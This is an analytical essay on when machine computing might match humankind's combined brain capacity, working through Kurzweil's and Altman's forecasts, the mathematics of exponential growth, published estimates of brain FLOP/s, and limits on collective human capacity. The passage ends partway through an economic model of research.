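# Comparing computing power with the capacity of humankind, and reasoning about exponential growth

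## The claim that computers will match humankind, and the quantities it uses

Writers on technology have long compared the speed of computers with estimates of the speed of the human brain, and forecast when one would overtake the other. A more ambitious forecast is that machines will at some date have as much computing capacity as all living people combined. Here, the species threshold means the amount of machine computing at which this happens. To predict when machines will reach it, a forecaster needs to estimate how much computing human brains do and extrapolate the growth of machine computing. Computing has grown exponentially for decades, and psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate such growth. Someone who doubts the forecast may therefore have found a real weakness in it, or may have underestimated how fast computing grows.

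### Kurzweil's version and Altman's

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil (2001) estimated the capacity of one human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (a 2 followed by sixteen zeros). He got this figure by multiplying the number of neurons, the connections per neuron and the speed of each connection. He rounded the human race to ten billion brains, or 10^10, which gave a total of 2 × 10^26 calculations per second. He forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2049, and that one cent would buy it around 2059.

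*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, repeats the calculation. Its figures are 10^16 for one brain and 10^26 for the human race, half the earlier ones, but the $1,000 date is still around 2049. At the growth rates Kurzweil assumed, a factor of two shifts the date by less than a year. He had already remarked in the 2001 essay that even a large error in the brain estimate would move his dates by relatively few years.

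In a keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar claim with a much nearer date. He said OpenAI believed that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. If that was right, he said, more of the world's intellectual capacity "could reside inside of data centers than outside" by the end of 2028, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He called this an extraordinary statement and added that "of course we could be wrong", but he thought it deserved serious consideration.

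Altman gave no unit and no figures for a brain or the data centres. Taken literally, what lies outside data centres also includes every phone and laptop. Some press reports narrowed the comparison to people. Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028* describes the data centres as surpassing "human minds", whereas Outlook Business kept his wording. He repeated the claim on 11 March at an infrastructure summit that the investment firm BlackRock held in Washington. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, paraphrased him there as comparing cognitive capacity inside data centres with human capacity outside them, again with late 2028 as a possible date. He therefore probably means to compare data centres with people, though it is still unclear what he means by capacity.

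### The argument in four premises

Written out as an argument, the claim looks like this:

1. One human brain is worth X operations per second.
2. All living humans, N of them, are worth N × X operations per second.
3. Machines will reach N × X operations per second by date T.
4. Equal numbers of operations per second mean equal capacity.

The conclusion is that machines will have the capacity of all living humans by date T. Kurzweil gave a value for every quantity in the argument. Altman gave only T, and he may have reasoned differently, since he tied his claim to the arrival of superintelligence. Checking his claim by counting computers still requires the other three premises.

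The evidence for the first premise is neuroscientific data on how many neurons and connections a brain has and how often they are active. These data don't determine X on their own, because someone still has to decide which events in a neuron amount to an operation. In a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith sorted the possible meanings of "FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" into four groups and argued that each has problems. (FLOP/s is the usual measure of a computer's arithmetic speed.) He settled for a looser measure, a budget of operations large enough in principle to perform the tasks that a brain performs. This budget needn't be the one correct equivalent of a brain, and an engineer could know it without knowing how to build a system that uses it well.

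In the second premise, N comes from population statistics. Kurzweil's figure of ten billion is somewhat too high for today's population of a little over eight billion, but an error of that size hardly matters here. Multiplying one brain's capacity by N does need support, because it treats humankind as a collection of separate brains. The relevant evidence would be about how people perform in groups, where they divide up work and also duplicate a good deal of it.

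The third premise depends on industrial statistics, such as chip sales, prices, speeds and spending on data centres, and on extrapolation from them. Once someone has fixed X and N and said which machines count, this is the only premise anyone can check by waiting and counting.

The fourth differs from the others because, if equal operations do not bring equal capacity in the sense people care about, there may be no date at which computers match humankind. An X that is a hundred times too low would only change the date. The evidence here has to come from what computers accomplish with a given amount of computing. Kurzweil called hardware a necessary but not sufficient condition, and expected engineers to obtain the missing software largely by copying the design of the brain. The forecasting project AI Impacts reconstructed his reasoning, with page references, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity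 is Near* and found a gap at this point. Kurzweil argued that the software would develop fast, but he didn't estimate that progress in years or compare it with progress in hardware, so a reader can't tell whether the software would arrive in time. He also pointed to advantages that machines have over brains, such as accuracy and the ability to run at peak capacity. AI Impacts replied that having some advantages is not the same as being better overall, which seems right.

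### Operations, capacity and capability

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second, whereas engineers also use plain FLOP for the total number of operations in a long computation. The blog post *the singularity* (2025) puts the main training run of a model like OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at around 2 × 10^26 FLOP. This is a total over about 100 days, or roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's figure for the human race is 10^26 per second, and a machine running at that rate would finish the training run in two seconds.

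Counts of operations depend on conventions. Our World in Data's *AI training computation* counts a multiplication with an addition attached as two operations, although some sources count it as one. It makes no adjustment for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits. Kurzweil's "calculation" is a different unit. In his brain estimate, it is an event at a connection between two neurons. His projections for computers from 2000 onwards assume the corresponding operation in an artificial neural network, which he thought was at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional calculation. Treating one of his calculations as one FLOP is therefore a choice made for convenience.

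Differences of this sort matter less here than elsewhere because the numbers span such a wide range. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so an estimate that is right "to within an order of magnitude" may be up to ten times too high or too low. The figures for one brain (10^16) and the human race (10^26) are ten orders of magnitude apart.

Everything so far has been about capacity, which is how much processing a system can do per unit of time. Capability is which tasks the system can do, and how well. A thousand pocket calculators have a thousand times the capacity of one but the same capability. Kurzweil blurred the two in his list of dates by calling 2 × 10^16 calculations per second one human brain "capability". Later in the same essay, he warned that the computational capacity of a brain, or of whole nations of brains, would not automatically produce human levels of capability.

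Altman's phrase "intellectual capacity" could be read either way. At the BlackRock event he then described a second threshold, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. This is the point at which the head of a major company, the president of a major country or a Nobel Prize-winning scientist can no longer do the job without making heavy use of AI. He thought it might take a little longer to reach than the first, though probably not much. To tell whether the world had reached it, one would have to look at how such people work, because adding up operations would not show it.

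### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when equal periods of time multiply it by equal factors. If d is the doubling time, the period in which the quantity doubles, then

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the amount at the start and N(t) the amount after a time t. (N here is an amount of computing, no longer a number of people.)

Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and doubles that number every two years. It has 2,000 after two years and 4,000 after four. After ten years and five doublings, it has 1,000 × 2^5 = 32,000. Someone who looked only at the first two years would see a gain of 500 chips a year and, assuming that gain stayed constant, would expect 6,000 after ten years.

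Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

log N(t) = log N0 + (t/d) × log 2

and this is the equation of a straight line, because t appears only multiplied by a constant. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as tall as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Each doubling raises the line by the same height. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and a line that bends shows that the doubling time itself is changing. A tenfold increase always takes about 3.3 doublings, which for the company with the chips means six and a half years or a little more.

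The same formula, solved for t, gives the time needed to reach a threshold:

t = d × log2(threshold / N0)

The logarithm to base 2 is the number of doublings remaining. The company needs almost exactly ten doublings, or twenty years, to go from 1,000 chips to a million.

All this holds only while d stays the same, and Kurzweil did not think that it would. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines on a logarithmic scale, and the line curved upwards. Before 1950, the doubling time was three years; it then fell to two years and later to one. He built that acceleration into his price formula, and his dates reflect it. He expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computing around 2023 and the human race's worth around 2049. That is ten orders of magnitude, or 33 doublings, in 26 years, an average of one doubling about every nine and a half months. With a constant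 doubling time of one year, the same increase would take until about 2056.

### Four thresholds under one name

People who say that machines will reach 10^26 operations per second may mean any of four quantities, which can reach that level decades apart.

Kurzweil predicts that $1,000 of computing will match the capacity of humankind in 2049. Computing power per $1,000 is a good measure of technical progress, but his date is a poor guide to when all computers combined will match humankind. That would happen much earlier, because the world spends far more than $1,000 on computers.

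Another quantity is the speed of one machine. Kurzweil used this measure for a single brain, and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010 and personal computers around 2020. In June 2025 the fastest system on the TOP500 list of supercomputers was El Capitan, at a US Department of Energy laboratory, with 1.742 × 10^18 FLOP/s according to the figures quoted in *the singularity*. At 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, that equals the capacity of about 174 people. Matching the human race would take about 57 million such machines.

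The third quantity is the computing capacity produced in a year. By AI Impacts' reconstruction, Kurzweil's book has $1,000 buying about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, when the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computation. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so it would buy a billion times 10^17, or 10^26, calculations per second. The industry would then be producing computing capacity equal to humankind's every year, roughly fifteen years before anyone could buy that much for $1,000. Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045 for what he called the Singularity, is also based on annual production. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book. AI Impacts saw no clear reason why disruption should come at a billionfold excess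 rather than at a simple match, a decade or more earlier.

The last is the whole installed stock. A stock is everything in place at one moment, and a flow is what is added per quarter or year. The people alive today are a stock, so the comparison should be with the machines already installed. Altman's claim about the capacity that will "reside" in data centres is also most naturally read as being about a stock. AI Impacts criticised Kurzweil for drawing a conclusion about stocks from flows, though it judged the two to be fairly close in practice if hardware lasts only a few years.

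How close they are also depends on the speed of growth. The research organisation Epoch AI counts AI computing in H100-equivalents, as in its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and 2.7 times as much was installed that year as in 2024. When a stock triples in a year, at least two thirds of it is less than a year old. If no older chips were retired, the stock is one and a half times the year's additions, and at that pace it would pass any given threshold only four or five months before yearly production did. If the stock instead doubled every five years, again with no retirements, a year's additions would be about 13% of it, and the two dates would be nearly fifteen years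 apart. Kurzweil's shortcut therefore causes only a small error in the date while growth is as fast as it was in 2025, but a large one if growth slows.

Kurzweil's later estimate of 10^16 for one brain equals ten H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses, and his estimate of 10^26 for the human race equals 100 billion.

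## Estimates of the computing power of one human brain

Kurzweil's 10^16 is one of many published figures for the brain. AI Impacts (2015) found estimates running from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Scientists disagree about neurons, but much of this spread arises because the estimators were answering different questions. Some estimated the computing power needed to simulate the physics and chemistry of a brain. Others estimated what it would take to reproduce the signals that brain cells send to one another, or to match people at tasks such as recognising a face or writing a program, by any method that works. Simulating the physics takes by far the most computing power, because a program that only has to perform a task can leave out whatever makes no difference to the result.

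Most estimates start from the same few facts. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically and chemically. When incoming signals push the voltage across a neuron's membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse. The spike travels to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it can release chemicals that slightly raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. Most counts of synapses fall between 10^14 and 10^15 (Carlsmith 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*). Synapses are hard to count more exactly because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

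### The cost of simulating the physics

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the project of copying a brain into software. They listed eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules down to quantum mechanics, and put a price on most of them. To do so, they multiplied the number of things a program must keep track of by the operations each one needs per time step, and then by the number of steps per second. These are some of their figures:

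| What the program follows | Number of things | FLOP per thing and step | Steps per second | FLOP/s given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Voltages and currents inside neurons | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of metabolites | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
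| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The factors in the row for spiking neurons multiply to 10^19, which doesn't match the total listed, an inconsistency that Carlsmith also noticed. An appendix seems to contain a larger error. It says that a model with 10^4 compartments in each of 10^11 neurons needs 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 1,200 operations per second for each compartment, citing a 2004 comparison of neuron models by Eugene Izhikevich. Carlsmith reads that comparison as giving 1,200 operations per millisecond, which would make the total 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

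In an informal poll at a workshop held for the roadmap, most participants expected emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolites. That leaves a range of seven orders of magnitude in computing power, even among people interested enough in brain emulation to attend. Sandberg and Bostrom projected that if supercomputer prices kept falling as they had, a million dollars would buy enough computing power for the spiking model by 2019 and for the metabolite model by 2044. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, the dates were 2042 and 2087.

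Whether a program can safely leave out the molecules depends on scale separation, which means that small-scale details don't affect behavior at a larger scale. An engineer can predict what a computer will do from its bits without following the electric currents underneath, because the details of the currents don't affect the bits. If synapses are like that, a simple rule can stand in for their chemistry. But in turbulent air, small-scale motion affects the large-scale flow, so a simulation that leaves it out goes wrong.

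Neuroscientists still don't know which case the brain resembles. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe which biological details a faithful emulation needs as a central unresolved question. They call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, whereas a simulation only has to produce the same outputs.

They also estimate the computation needed for standard neuron models. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, loses some of the total over time and fires at a threshold, takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond. For 10^11 neurons, the simple model needs roughly 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s and the detailed one about 10^17, excluding synapses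 and the branches of the cell. Simulating individual molecules looks unrealistic even for a single neuron. For brains the size of a mammal's, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, so FLOP/s don't measure the scarce resources.

### Counting the signals

Most estimators ignore the chemistry and count spikes. They multiply the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive, and the result by the number of operations that one arrival is worth. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* contains a calculation of this kind, in which Kurzweil priced a detailed simulation:

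10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 calculations per second

The thousand calculations per transaction account for nonlinear effects, such as two inputs on the same branch of a neuron having more effect together than they would separately. Removing this factor of a thousand leaves 10^16. Kurzweil also preferred 10^16, but he presented it as the computing power needed for a functional simulation, meaning a program that does the same job as each brain region without copying its neurons one by one.

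Kurzweil's book drew on two such programs, according to the survey of earlier estimates in Carlsmith's report. Lloyd Watts's work on how people locate sounds scaled up to 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of a piece of the cerebellum with 10^4 neurons needed 10^8 calculations per second, which scaled up to 10^15. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 is higher than both, which leaves some margin for error in functional estimates but is not enough to run his own detailed simulation.

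Kurzweil's rate of 10^2 transactions per second is probably much too high. Neurons can fire that fast for a while, but spikes use energy. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Lennie's own estimate for the cortex was 0.16 per second. If the average is between 0.1 and 1, as Carlsmith assumed, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections handle only 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second, and his estimate falls from 10^19 to between 10^16 and 10^17.

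Carlsmith's main estimate, by what he called the mechanistic method, has the same form:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP per spike is enough for the simplest model, in which a spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount. One study he cites found at least 4.7 bits of information in the strength of a synapse, and he guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. The upper figure of 100 allows for complications. For example, a synapse's effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and another researcher, Sarpeshkar, had counted 40 FLOP for that.

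He also estimated the computing power needed to determine whether each neuron fires. At 100 to 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, this again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and the top of the range is enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron. He was less sure about learning, but thought the same range might cover it, partly because some of the processes involved are slow. He thought glial cells (the brain's other main type of cell), electric fields and chemicals that spread through the tissue probably matter but wouldn't add much to the total, since each is slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than ordinary signalling.

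From this and three other methods, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so his mechanistic range is equivalent to between a hundredth of an H100 and a hundred H100s. He trained as a philosopher and consulted more than thirty experts, but he warned that the way he found them plausibly favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

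His arithmetic also assumes that a synapse requires no computation while no spike arrives, which isn't true of many brain simulations. A program that updates every synapse once a millisecond performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, whatever the neurons are doing, and each update takes at least one operation.

A more recent estimate shows how sensitive such calculations are to the firing rate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 10^3 to 10^4 operations and by a maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 per second, the fastest that a neuron's recovery time allows. With Carlsmith's average rates, the same formula would give about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

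I think the average firing rate is a better basis for the estimate than the maximum. One reason to use the maximum is that engineers also rate chips by peak speed, but a well-programmed chip can run close to its peak for months. By Lennie's figures, a brain with every neuron firing a thousand times a second would need several hundred times its normal energy supply.

### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach starts from a part of the brain whose job people understand well enough to program. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it does so about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so

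10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

would match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which brings the total to 10^14.

Moravec had earlier published lower figures. Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he began in the early 1970s with 10^12, from a count of switching operations. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. The higher estimate barely changed his predicted date, because he had also found that computing was getting cheaper faster than before. He had expected a $10,000 computer to reach the old target by 2020 or 2030, and now expected a $1,000 computer to reach the new one by about 2030.

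The weak point in Moravec's estimate is the assumption that the retina only detects edges and movement. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his study, Carlsmith (2020) objected that it does much more, such as anticipating motion, signaling that something expected has failed to appear, and adapting to different lighting. Deep neural networks that predict the output of real retinal cells suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for one retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The whole brain is equivalent to 10^3 to 10^6 retinas, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure therefore gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and scaling up the figure from the networks gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gave the higher range little weight because researchers built these networks to predict cells accurately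 and did not show that the task needs so much computing.

Carlsmith tried the same approach on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-classifying network, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. He assumed that classifying pictures takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that fully human performance would take a hundred times as much computation as the network uses. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He called both assumptions "very made-up", and other plausible values give 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

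Moravec's estimate of 10^14 allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he said was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. He was estimating the computing power needed for efficient programs that imitate what a group of a thousand neurons achieves together. His estimate and Kurzweil's 10^19 can therefore both be right.

### Limits from energy and communication

Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, gives a rough upper limit on the brain's computing power. The brain runs on about 20 watts. With that much power, an ideal computer could perform about 7 × 10^21 operations per second if each erased a single bit, or about 10^21 if the operations were 8-bit FLOP. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain takes more than this, but he didn't treat the argument as a proof. The brain may not work through anything like FLOP,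 and in theory a machine can carry out long computations while erasing very few bits.

Another approach is to compare how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts treated each spike arriving at a synapse as a step along a link in a network, which put the brain at 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers had around 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every such step per second. A brain with the same ratio would have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is little reason to expect the same ratio, because engineers choose it to suit the programs their computers run. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison and found the brain's communication no better than that of a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with about 10^14 FLOP/s.

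### A deep network for one neuron

The best-known evidence for a much higher figure is a 2020 experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They fed random inputs to the synapses of a detailed computer model of one type of neuron from the cortex, and trained an artificial neural network to predict the simulated neuron's voltage and spikes to the millisecond. A network of seven layers, with 128 channels in each, accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage and scored 0.991 out of 1 at distinguishing moments with a spike from moments without one.

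Carlsmith estimates that the brain would need about 10^21 FLOP/s if each of its 10^11 neurons needed a network like this. That is 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, ten thousand times as much as a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model needs. One brain would then have the computing power of about a million H100s.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that a neuron merely adds up its inputs. But the network was imitating another computer model, and neuroscientists don't know how closely such models match living neurons. The experiment also used random inputs, which may be harder to handle than those a neuron normally receives. In a 2018 study listed in Carlsmith's full report, Ujfalussy and colleagues used a detailed model of a different cortical neuron, with inputs resembling those in a living brain. They predicted its voltage with over 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying a single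 nonlinear function to the total.

It is also unclear how much accuracy a working brain needs. A real neuron responds somewhat differently each time an animal sees the same thing, and if the brain mostly relies on how often neurons fire, predicting each spike to the millisecond is unnecessary. Beniaguev's result is best read as an upper estimate for one way of imitating a neuron, because a network of that size is enough but a much smaller program might be too.

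### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in the journal Neuron at the end of 2024 by the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The paper gives figures of the same order for other skilled activities. The senses, by contrast, take in something like 10^9 bits per second.

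Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in Nature Neuroscience in 2025 that the brain works at more than 10 bits per second, because that figure leaves out the control of the body, much of which happens without awareness. Counting the characters a typist produces, for example, ignores that the typist is also sitting upright and coordinating dozens of muscles.

A brain could need a lot of computing even if 10 bits per second were exactly right. Bits per second measure how many different things a person could have done, whereas FLOP/s measure the work of choosing among them. In a chess position with 32 legal moves, the player's choice carries at most five bits, but a program may perform billions of operations to find a good move. The finding does suggest that a machine could do a typist's job while exchanging very little information with the world, but the machine might still need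 a lot of computing to get from input to output.

Carlsmith had other reasons to think that the requirement might be lower than 10^13. Groups of neurons often behave similarly, so modelling each neuron may be wasteful. Evolution was also limited to slow, unreliable parts and couldn't redesign the brain from scratch. He found these reasons more convincing than those for going above 10^17, but added that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary.

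### What recent work uses

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly reuse these numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same estimate, which is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year. It then raises this to 10^24 FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, and allows for an error of two orders of magnitude either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17.

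The agreement among the three figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them come from the same report. Carlsmith made a similar complaint about the older estimates. Most of them multiply the number of synapses by firing rates, so they would all be wrong if that approach is mistaken. The range of 10^15 to 10^17 is also narrower than the one Carlsmith found plausible for the mechanistic method alone.

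### Whether a brain performs operations at all

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses its figure as a reference unit and explicitly doesn't claim that a computer with that many FLOP/s would reproduce a mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* points out that brains don't do arithmetic on floating-point numbers, so any figure in FLOP/s is a translation. It might correspond to a real quantity, the number of operations that the brain performs in its own way, or only to the computing power needed to imitate a brain on one kind of machine.

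A simple formula gives the position of a falling stone with a handful of multiplications, but simulating every atom in the stone would take far more computing power. A stone as heavy as a brain has a few times 10^25 atoms. At the rates in the last row of Sandberg and Bostrom's table, simulating them would take at least 10^43 FLOP/s, about the same as for the brain. Since the stone isn't calculating anything, this figure can't be a measure of thought. It depends on how much matter is simulated and in how much detail.

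Estimates that count spikes largely avoid this problem. One part of the brain affects another, and ultimately the muscles, through spikes, which is a reason to count them and leave out most of the molecules. There is no similar reason to count particular events inside a stone and leave out the rest.

A wind tunnel is a harder case, because people do use it to get answers. Engineers can measure the forces on a model wing in moving air, or they can compute the airflow at great expense. The air does no arithmetic, but the tunnel can still be said to be worth a certain number of FLOP/s, if this means the computing power the engineers would need to replace it. That number would fall if someone wrote a better program or if the engineers accepted a rougher answer, although the air would move exactly as before. The tunnel also can't be used for other computations, such as the company's payroll.

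Many cognitive scientists would say that a brain, unlike a wind tunnel, computes. Even if they are right, its operations needn't correspond to any particular number of FLOP. Carlsmith compared the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can work out how many bricks would be enough to bridge the same river, but the steel bridge isn't made of bricks. His own estimates avoid the problem because they only cover how many FLOP would be enough to match the brain's performance, without assuming that the brain does anything resembling a FLOP.

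The estimate also depends on whether the brain has to imitate the computer or the computer has to imitate the brain. A person with a pencil needs many seconds to multiply two ten-digit numbers, so by that test a brain performs well under one FLOP/s and a single phone outperforms humankind. The test clearly underrates brains, which didn't evolve to do long multiplication. Making a chip imitate synapses also somewhat underrates the chip, because each FLOP involves many simpler switching events. An observer who counted those events, as estimators count spikes, could credit the chip with far more operations than its FLOP/s rating.

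In the argument for the species threshold, X is best understood as the amount of computing that would be enough to do a brain's work with software of a given quality. This amount is uncertain. If the world's stock of AI computing kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, raising the estimate from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s per brain would delay the date by more than eight years. The amount can also fall as programmers find ways to do the same work with less computing, so machines could reach the threshold even if no one installed another chip.

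## Whether a species is the sum of its brains

Kurzweil estimated the processing capacity of humankind by multiplying his figure for one brain by the number of people. This is the right way to calculate how much processing all human brains do in a second. It is less clear whether the total measures what humankind can accomplish, because people divide up work, get in one another's way and use knowledge that others discovered.

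### Whom and what to count

A count of humankind's physical capacity should include babies and people who are asleep, since a sleeping brain uses almost as much energy as a waking one, and a small child has more synapses than an adult. Someone who wants to know how much work people can do would leave them out. If people are awake for 16 hours a day, about 5.3 billion of the world's eight billion people are awake at any moment, on average. Roughly 3.6 billion people have a job or are looking for one. If each works 40 of the week's 168 hours, fewer than 900 million are working at any moment, on average.

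The narrowest count is about a tenth of the widest. If machine computing triples every year, choosing one over the other moves the date when machines match humankind's computing power by about two years, much less than the uncertainty about a single brain does. Forecasters should still count chips and brains the same way. Chips also sit idle, so their rated speed should be compared with all living brains, and their actual use with hours worked.

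A count of hours worked also leaves out unused ability. In a summary on *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, the economist Charles Jones asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from inventing.

Tools and institutions are harder to account for. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that political, legal and scientific institutions process information and can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". But most of a court's processing happens in the heads of judges, lawyers and clerks, which the count already includes, so a separate figure for institutions would count that processing twice. Institutions belong on the human side because they change how much the brains accomplish. Writing, which mostly adds memory, belongs there for a similar reason.

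Computers are different because the forecast compares people with them. If H is the capacity of all brains and M is the capacity of all machines, M can overtake H but never H + M. So if the human side includes the computers people use, machines can't reach the threshold.

Computers are easy to exclude from humankind's capacity when counting operations, but hard to exclude when counting results. Suppose an engineer designs a bridge with simulation software. Without the software the design would take years, and without the engineer there would be no design. Nearly all of the result could be credited to either one, so crediting both in this way would count it almost twice. The only way to avoid double counting is to compare computers with people who have pencils, libraries and courts but no computers, although humankind no longer works that way.

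### Why the total may be less than the sum

People communicate slowly. If Zheng and Meister are right that a person's behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, humankind as a whole sends out about 8 × 10^10 bits per second. By Carlsmith's figures, a single brain's synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes each second. A group of n people also contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who could talk to each other, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Managers and committees exist partly so that most of these pairs don't need to.

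Some steps also have to wait for others. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that such steps limit how much extra processors can speed up a job. If n workers can share a fraction p of the work, and one worker has to do the rest alone, the job goes faster by a factor of

S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Amdahl's law describes how the part of a job that can't be shared limits the speed-up from adding people. If a job takes one person 100 hours, and 95 of those hours of work can be shared, 19 people can finish the shared part in five hours and the whole job in ten, a tenfold speed-up. A hundred people need just under six hours, about a 17-fold speed-up. Eight billion people would still need five hours for the part that can't be shared, so the speed-up never exceeds 20. The formula assumes that dividing up the work takes no time, so real groups do worse.

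Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. In 1988 John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories objected that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. Much of what humankind does fits his description better. Billions of people cook dinner in parallel, and twice as many people would cook twice as many dinners. Amdahl's limit matters for a single problem that everyone wants solved, such as finding a vaccine.

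Researchers share problems of that kind, and they sometimes do the same work twice. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a model of research that later economists extended. Leaving out a term for products that merely replace older ones, the version in Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, is

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is the amount spent on research, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplication, which Jones and Williams call "stepping on toes". Two researchers may independently find the same improvement to a printer, or two firms may race for one patent. If λ = 1, there is no duplication and doubling research doubles the number of new ideas, whereas if λ = 0.5, it produces only 41% more.

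To estimate λ, Jones and Williams used a formula that connects it to the measured return on research:

λ = (return on research × research share of output) / productivity growth

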